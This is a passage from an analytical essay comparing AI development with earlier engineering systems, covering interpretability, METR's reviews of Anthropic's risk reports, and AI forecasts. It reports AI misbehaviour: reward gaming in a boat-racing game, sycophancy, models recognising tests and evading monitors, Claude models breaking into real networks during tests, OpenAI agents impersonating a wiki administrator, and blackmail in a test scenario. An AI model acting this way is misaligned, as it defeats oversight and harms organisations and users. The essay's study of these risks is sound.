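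Another objection is that the formula could forbid everything. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, and any argument that it won't might contain a flaw. Ord and colleagues answer that no plausible mechanism connects pencils with the end of the world, so holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to cause a disaster as dropping it. This is a sensible answer for pencils, but it helps less with a new machine when someone has suggested a mechanism that most experts consider absurd, as Bethe considered the idea that the air could catch fire. The reader then has to judge for herself how plausible the mechanism is, because the formula can't determine that.

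The formula also matters only when the calculated risk is very low, as the last row of the table shows. An engineer whose analysis gives a 1 in 100 chance of failure should spend her time on the failures she knows about. But when the calculated risk is already extremely small, making it even smaller achieves nothing, as the third row shows. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, one of the LHC safety report's authors, mentioned probabilities below 10<sup>−40</sup> in a talk. If the chance of a flaw in the analysis is 1 in 1,000, that figure is no more reassuring than 1 in a billion.

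A second, independent argument helps much more. If two safety arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, as in the fourth row. Ord and colleagues praise the LHC's case about black holes for this reason. If black holes don't evaporate, they should still carry a charge that stops them inside the Earth and the Sun. If they lose that charge, the survival of the dense stars is still evidence against any danger. These arguments share some physics, so their flaws may not be fully independent, but a mistake in one would not necessarily invalidate the others.

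Ord and colleagues also recommend having other people repeat the calculations, and setting up a "red" team to argue that the danger is real while a "blue" team tries to assess it objectively. Someone with a partial view can do valuable work on a red team. She may not be able to follow all 30 steps of a safety argument, but she can check a step she knows better than the people who wrote it.

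## What AI engineers can and cannot see of the systems they build

Physicists could rule out a disaster at the Large Hadron Collider without understanding every part of it, because cosmic rays had already caused similar collisions many times. AI developers have no such record for a new model, so they have to judge it by what they know about the model itself. They know less about it than most engineers know about their products, because they write only the program that trains the model, and its behaviour emerges from the training.

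### Written code and learned behaviour

Chatbots and AI agents run on large language models, which are neural networks. A network turns text into numbers, then multiplies and adds them in many layers until it arrives at a prediction of the next word or word fragment. The result depends on numbers called weights, of which a large model has hundreds of billions. Engineers don't choose these. They write a program that starts with random weights, gives the network some text, measures how badly it predicts what comes next, and nudges every weight in the direction that would have reduced the error. In its simplest form, the rule for one weight is

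*w*<sub>new</sub> = *w* − *η* × d*L*/d*w*,

where *L* is the error, d*L*/d*w* is how fast the error rises as the weight rises, and *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step. If a weight is 0.5, the error rises at a rate of 2, and *η* is 0.01, the new weight is 0.5 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.48. The program repeats this for every weight, over trillions of words. In later stages of training, it rewards the model for answers that people like or for completing tasks correctly.

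An engineer can read this rule in a minute, and it is the same whether the model ends up writing good poetry or flattering its users. AT&T's engineers could trace the telephone crash of 1990 to one misplaced instruction and remove it, but no line of code makes a language model flatter people, because the habit is spread across its weights. Someone who had read all of an AI company's code would still have to run the model to find out what it does, and could try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. For a model that recognises 50,000 words and word fragments, there are about 10<sup>47</sup> possible inputs just ten words or fragments long.

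The Cobalt's engineers could have learned about the airbags from a colleague, but nobody at an AI company can look up why a model gave a particular answer.

Engineers choose the training text and the rewards, and they know from experience roughly what each does. They can predict quite well how fast the average error will fall as they add data and computing power, but they find it much harder to predict which abilities and habits the system will gain as it improves.

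### Jack Clark and the burning boat

Jack Clark, a former technology journalist who co-founded the AI company Anthropic, called AI "more akin to something grown than something made" in his speech *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025). He said that developers set up the right conditions and get something more complex than they could have designed.

His main example dates from December 2016, when he and Dario Amodei, both then at OpenAI, published a video of an AI agent playing a boat-racing game. They had trained it to get a high score, and it found that it could do this without finishing the race. It kept circling to drive through a barrel worth points, bouncing off walls and catching fire along the way. If finishing took two minutes and earned 1,000 points, while circling earned 100 points every ten seconds, circling would earn 1,200 points in the same time. An agent that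 learns only from the score would then have no reason to finish.

The game counted points correctly, and the training program found a way to get more of them. Combining the two caused trouble because the score only roughly matched what the programmers wanted. Clark argues that a language model has the same problem when its training rewards it for seeming helpful. A friend of his has manic episodes and sometimes announces he will sell everything and start a new life. Clark tells him to sleep on it, but a chatbot may tell him it's a great idea.

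The boat example is too easy in one way, because anyone who watched the boat for a minute could see something had gone wrong. People find it harder to spot the fault in a chatbot that has learned to please them. The example also doesn't show that such faults lead to catastrophe, and Clark doesn't claim it does.

Clark gives two further reasons for fear. Anthropic's tests of a new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed a jump in "situational awareness": it sometimes acted as though it knew it was an AI tool. This frightens him because something complicated is happening inside the model that its makers can't fully explain or predict, whether or not it was really aware of anything. He also saw AI systems writing parts of the software used to train their successors, and he could not rule out that they would one day want to influence how people design them.

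Yet he called himself an optimist. Over ten years, he had repeatedly seen new abilities appear as developers used more computing power, and he saw no technical obstacle ahead. He was also optimistic that people could align AI systems, which means getting them to act as people want, though he said success wasn't certain. He advised the public to make companies publish what they know about matters such as jobs, mental health and misaligned systems.

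Clark has watched this work up close for most of a decade, so his speech is useful evidence of what it is like to build something nobody fully understands. It is weaker evidence of how dangerous the result will be, because he sees the inside of one company, which sells the systems he describes, and listeners cannot check his impressions as they could a test result.

### Divided work and code that nobody wrote

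AI developers divide their work as other engineers do. One team gathers text, another runs the first stage of training, and others design the rewards, test for dangerous abilities or build the products. A change in one team's rewards can alter how a model behaves in another team's product, so these engineers face the limit of scope as well as the limit of depth.

AI now writes much of the code too. It generated 25 percent of Google's new code in October 2024, 50 percent a year later, and then 75 percent, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Human developers review this code, but 404 Media reports that Google employees joke about how hard that is, because the AI produces so much of it and "no one understands the code because no one wrote it". One employee said that testing and human review had become the bottlenecks. If AI doubles the amount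 of code and reviewers work the same hours, they have half as much time for each line.

In October, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that about 88 percent of code changes at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, still needed a human to steer or contribute. At a company that made 10,000 changes a day, the other 12 percent would be about 1,200 changes that nobody had guided, though somebody might have checked them afterwards.

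AI can also help an engineer see more of the system. An AI tool can search millions of lines of code for everything that depends on her part, and it can answer questions about that code at any hour, even when her colleagues are busy. Whether engineers see more or less of the system depends on whether they use the tools to understand code or only to produce it.

Google has described AI's role in its own AI research in different ways. *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", and Decrypt reports that the company credited Argon's unusually high score on its internal index to more computing power and investment. A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits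 AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant that AI systems help scientists design, train and debug the next ones.

The two accounts are compatible if AI helps with many steps while slower steps, such as waiting for a training run, still set the pace. If AI halves the time for steps that take up 40 percent of a project's time, the project takes 80 percent as long. But the accounts differ in emphasis, and an engineer at Google would have trouble telling from them how much of the next model AI will build.

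### Reading a network neuron by neuron

Engineers can follow all of a language model's arithmetic, but doing so for one input is the same as running the model on that input, and it doesn't tell them what the model will do with a different one. Some critics say there is no mystery here because engineers know exactly how a language model works, which is true of the arithmetic. Anyone with a copy of the weights can follow every multiplication and, unlike a brain surgeon, can switch off any part of the network and see what changes.

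Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside networks, look for a more useful description. They began with neurons, the small units that each add up their inputs and pass on a number. If each neuron stood for one idea, researchers could understand a network by working out what each neuron stood for. But in one network that recognises images, a single neuron responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Many researchers concluded that networks mix unrelated ideas in each neuron, and built tools to separate them. One problem with these tools is that some common measures of their success can give good scores even on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing.

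In October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, challenged the standard view. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of the neurons in one open language model have a single main job, counting their positive and negative outputs separately. In November, Anthropic's researchers reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time.

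These findings weaken the claim that nobody can see inside a model. If they hold for the largest models, researchers can start from the parts they can interpret. But a behaviour may depend on many neurons at once. Suppose explaining one behaviour requires interpreting 20 neurons, and each has an independent 90 percent chance of being interpretable. The chance that all 20 are interpretable is 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 12 percent. This is a pessimistic case, because a researcher may not need every neuron, and the ones she can't interpret may matter little.

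She would also have to work out how the neurons affect one another. Pratt & Whitney's engineers knew what each of the 54 components in their engine did, but missed two strong interfaces between them. Similarly, a list of what each neuron does would do little to explain how the model will behave when a user asks it to run a company's accounts for a month.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Even if no engineer can see the whole system, a company might have a group that collects everybody's evidence and judges the overall risk. Anthropic publishes such judgements, and METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, has reviewed several of them.

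In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report about the risk that its models could automate research. METR agreed, partly because of its own tests, that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but found that Anthropic's evidence didn't show it. That evidence included a small, badly framed staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

The next report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), appeared in August and is 186 pages long. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on ai.rud.is, says that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It adds that Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability had become too easy for its models to be informative, and that a gap in one of the company's safety filters went unnoticed for eleven months.

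The report argues that severe, unknown misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". It supports this with four weaker claims that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", based on experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately designed training to go wrong, the training methods Anthropic actually used, and tests of the finished models.

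Combining weak evidence in this way can work, but only if the pieces don't share a flaw. Suppose a reader starts with even odds of hidden misalignment, and each of four pieces of evidence cuts those odds to a third. If the pieces are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 81, or about 1.2 percent. If one flaw makes three of them worthless, the odds fall only to 1 to 3, or 25 percent. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. This could be such a flaw, because a model that behaves well because it recognises a test could mislead people in several of these studies at once.

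METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed this argument in October. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

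A safety case based on a model's limited abilities holds whatever the model's motives, just as the physicists' calculation about setting fire to the atmosphere held whatever the source of heat. However, no practicable bomb could make enough air hot enough to matter, while each new AI model is meant to be more capable than the last. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a model has harmful aims and a 1 in 1,000 chance that a model with such aims could cause a disaster. The risk is 1 in 20,000. If the next model is just as likely to have harmful aims, but the chance that it could then cause a disaster is 1 in 10, the risk rises to 1 in 200.

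Companies also have people and other AI systems monitor models for suspicious actions. These monitors can read the reasoning that many models write out before answering. Monitoring can catch bad behaviour even when nobody understands its cause. But it covers only the activity that somebody has thought to watch, and a model may do some of its reasoning without writing it down. Examples in the internal report led Jurkovic and his colleagues at METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

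METR had much more access for two documents it published in November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but says those models had plausibly already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up research at the company. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but outsiders have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

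METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure what to make of it. Giving more people access would help with secrecy and with simple mistakes, such as the miscounted survey answer, but it might not resolve this uncertainty, since even the people with the widest view shared it.

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra thinks the field is not ready for formal audits, and in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) she calls the science of losing control of AI "nascent" at best. Companies report how well their models do on alignment tests, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests. Nobody has an agreed way to measure whether an AI system would try to escape human control, as bridge inspectors have for measuring a crack.

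### "Rogue" models and human decisions

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents between January and July 2026 in which Claude models broke into real organisations' computers during tests that were supposed to be simulations. An outside partner had built the tests to measure hacking skills. Anthropic ran them without the safeguards it puts on released models, as is normal for tests of this kind. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did because of a configuration mistake.

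This has the form of an interaction failure. A model with hacking skills does little harm in a sealed simulation, and a test computer with an internet connection does little harm if nobody uses it for attacks. The danger came from combining the two, and knowledge of them was split between organisations.

The incidents also show how hard it is to find out what a model has done. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of tests and reported three incidents on 30 July. The search had missed some records, and in August the company found a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that might have involved the internet, and found nothing else as serious.

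People disagree about how to describe such events. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts criticism of a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. The company later backed away from the letter, and Amodei agreed that it could have handled the matter better. Either a correct configuration or a model that stopped when it noticed signs that the targets were real would have prevented the break-ins.

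Many critics want to keep attention on the people who build AI systems. In *The System From Nowhere*, Salvaggio (2026) objects to headlines claiming that OpenAI's models "went rogue" when they hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had trained a model to be good at coding and cybersecurity, removed its protections and run it on a machine with a live network connection. Salvaggio finds it strange that anyone would train a model to find weaknesses and then be surprised when it does. He thinks that describing AI as a force that emerges by itself hides the role of the engineers who chose its data, its rewards and what counts as a good answer. He blames the industry's emphasis on speed rather than a single careless employee.

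In *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue,”* Moody (2026) also rejects the word but takes the incidents seriously. In one, OpenAI's agents used an old German-language wiki as a message board for solving tasks. They created an account that imitated an administrator's name by replacing one letter with an almost identical Cyrillic one. According to Moody, OpenAI seems to have known about the incident for many months before it became public.

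Salvaggio corrects a real mistake in how Clark speaks. A farmer can blame the weather for a spoiled crop, but a company that "grows" a model has chosen nearly all the conditions. Engineers can also fix many of these conditions without solving any deep problem, for example by having someone outside the team check that a test machine is offline.

Salvaggio's argument does little to remove the engineer's reason for concern. If nobody at OpenAI expected the model to break out, the people who chose its rewards and its network connection saw only part of the system and did not understand what their choices would do together. If somebody did expect it, the warning had no effect, as with *Challenger*. Salvaggio gives an engineer more places to look for danger, including her managers' deadlines, and some of these are easier to inspect than a model's weights.

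Archer and Suhendra (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, make a more philosophical objection. Ken Archer works on responsible AI at Microsoft, and Nobel Suhendra studies computer science at Oxford. They think the idea of a rogue superintelligence contradicts itself, because such a mind would have to be clever enough to overcome every human defence but too stupid to notice that its instructions had become absurd. They argue that a chess program can pursue a fixed goal blindly because nothing outside the rules of chess ever happens to it. In the real world, unexpected things keep disrupting plans, and an agent with general intelligence would reconsider whether its plan still made sense.

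They argue that language models can't do this, and call them "plot extenders", which continue whatever story the text has begun. On this view, a model that blackmails an employee in a test scenario to avoid being replaced is continuing a familiar plot, and the incident shows the limits of its intelligence. They hold that giving the model a body or more tools would not by itself change this.

This argument counts against one picture of disaster, in which an all-powerful machine follows a silly order to the letter. But whether that picture is contradictory depends on what stepping back from an order involves. A fraudster can reflect on his plan, understand that other people would object, and carry on because he wants the money. An AI system might likewise understand an objection without giving it any weight. Reflection makes it possible to change a goal but doesn't guarantee a better one.

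Archer and Suhendra's view also gives engineers plenty to worry about, as they acknowledge in their essay's subtitle, "But they still pose risks". A system that continues a plot without questioning it could do great harm if someone gave it passwords and a bank account. Their description resembles Clark's complaint that a chatbot will encourage a man during a manic episode. They disagree with Clark about what AI is, but like him, they expect it to carry on when a sensible person would stop.

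### Forecasts of what AI will become

Even an engineer who understood today's model perfectly would have to guess what the next one will be able to do. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the AI writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Most people had underestimated progress, especially members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records on other questions). AI experts came closer but also underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

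Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue would reach a rate of 90 billion dollars a year by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, it passed 100 billion in July. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, made a larger mistake on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. He predicted that the best model would score 32 percent by the end of 2026, but one had scored 94 percent by September.

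If forecasts keep erring in the same direction, engineers have reason to expect the next one to err that way too. Suppose a company expects a model that can break into most computer networks in 24 months, and plans to finish its defences in 18. If progress is twice as fast as expected, the model arrives after 12 months and the company spends the next six without the defences. If progress is half as fast, the company finishes its defences two and a half years early and loses some money. An engineer who had seen past forecasts repeatedly underestimate progress would have good reason to ask for the defences sooner.

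The record is short, though, and its errors are not independent, because the forecasters all failed to expect the same burst of progress. The same people could overestimate progress over the next 18 months if it slows. Todd's results support the view that AI will change quickly, but they provide little evidence about whether the changes will be harmful, because revenue and test scores measure how popular and capable AI is.

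The company leaders had the widest view of what was coming and the most to gain from optimism, yet their predictions were more accurate than those of outsiders with excellent general records. This also complicates the idea that people judge a system poorly when they are too close to it. It is some reason to take insiders seriously when they predict what a model will be able to do. It is a weaker reason to trust their predictions about the model's effects on the world, because nobody has yet measured the accuracy of those predictions in a comparable way.

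### AI compared with earlier systems

The earlier systems differed in how well engineers could test them, how much they learned from use, whether they could undo a mistake, and how long a record they had. AI does well on some of these and badly on others.

| System | Realistic testing before use | Feedback from use | Undoing a mistake | Track record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Shuttle | Limited, since a full test meant a flight | A few flights a year | Impossible once a flight had failed | 135 flights |
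| Boeing 737 MAX | Extensive, but without a faulty sensor in the key simulator tests | Many flights a day | Regulators could ground the fleet | Decades for older 737s, under two years for MCAS before the first crash |
| AT&T's telephone network | Laboratory tests | More than 115 million calls a day | Engineers could restore the old software | Years, mostly with earlier software |
| SDI's battle software | No realistic test possible | None before a war | Too late once an attack had begun | None |
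| A new frontier AI model | Huge numbers of trial tasks, though the model may recognise a test | Very large numbers of users | Easy for a model on the company's servers, impossible for published weights | Often only months |

AI models are cheap to test compared with rockets. A company can run a model on 100,000 tasks overnight, far more trials than any rocket gets. But AI models are also used on a much larger scale. If a model does something dangerous once in 10 million tasks, a test of 100,000 has about a 1 percent chance of revealing it. If users then give the model a billion tasks a week, it would happen about 100 times in the first week.

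Those users give developers feedback that SDI's designers could never have had. Developers hear about common faults quickly and can correct them in the next version. This works best for frequent, visible, small failures, such as bad advice or broken code, and poorly for a model that behaves differently when nobody is checking, because reports stay favorable until the conditions change. Feedback about the boat arrived in a minute, but Anthropic took about seven months to find out about the January break-in.

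The record also loses value with each new model. AT&T's network had run well for years before an update of a few lines brought it down, and AI companies change much more than that at a time. Anthropic acknowledges in its report that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger. Engineers can't apply the correction factors from spaceflight either. They could multiply a calculated risk of 1 in 1,000 by five, but Anthropic's overall rating is the word "low", which can't be multiplied.

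Copies of a model have the same weights, so they share the same faults. A hospital that has one copy write prescriptions and another check them gets less protection than it would from two independent pharmacists, just as AT&T's backup processors failed along with the main ones. A different company's model should be a better checker, but companies train their models on much of the same text.

How easily a release or a mistake can be undone varies more within AI than among the older systems. A company can withdraw a model from its own servers within minutes, but it can't recall one whose weights thousands of people have downloaded. Most chatbot mistakes are as easy to correct as a misprinted bill, but an agent with access to a company's network can do lasting damage before anyone looks at the logs. How often that happens depends on the permissions engineers set for each system.
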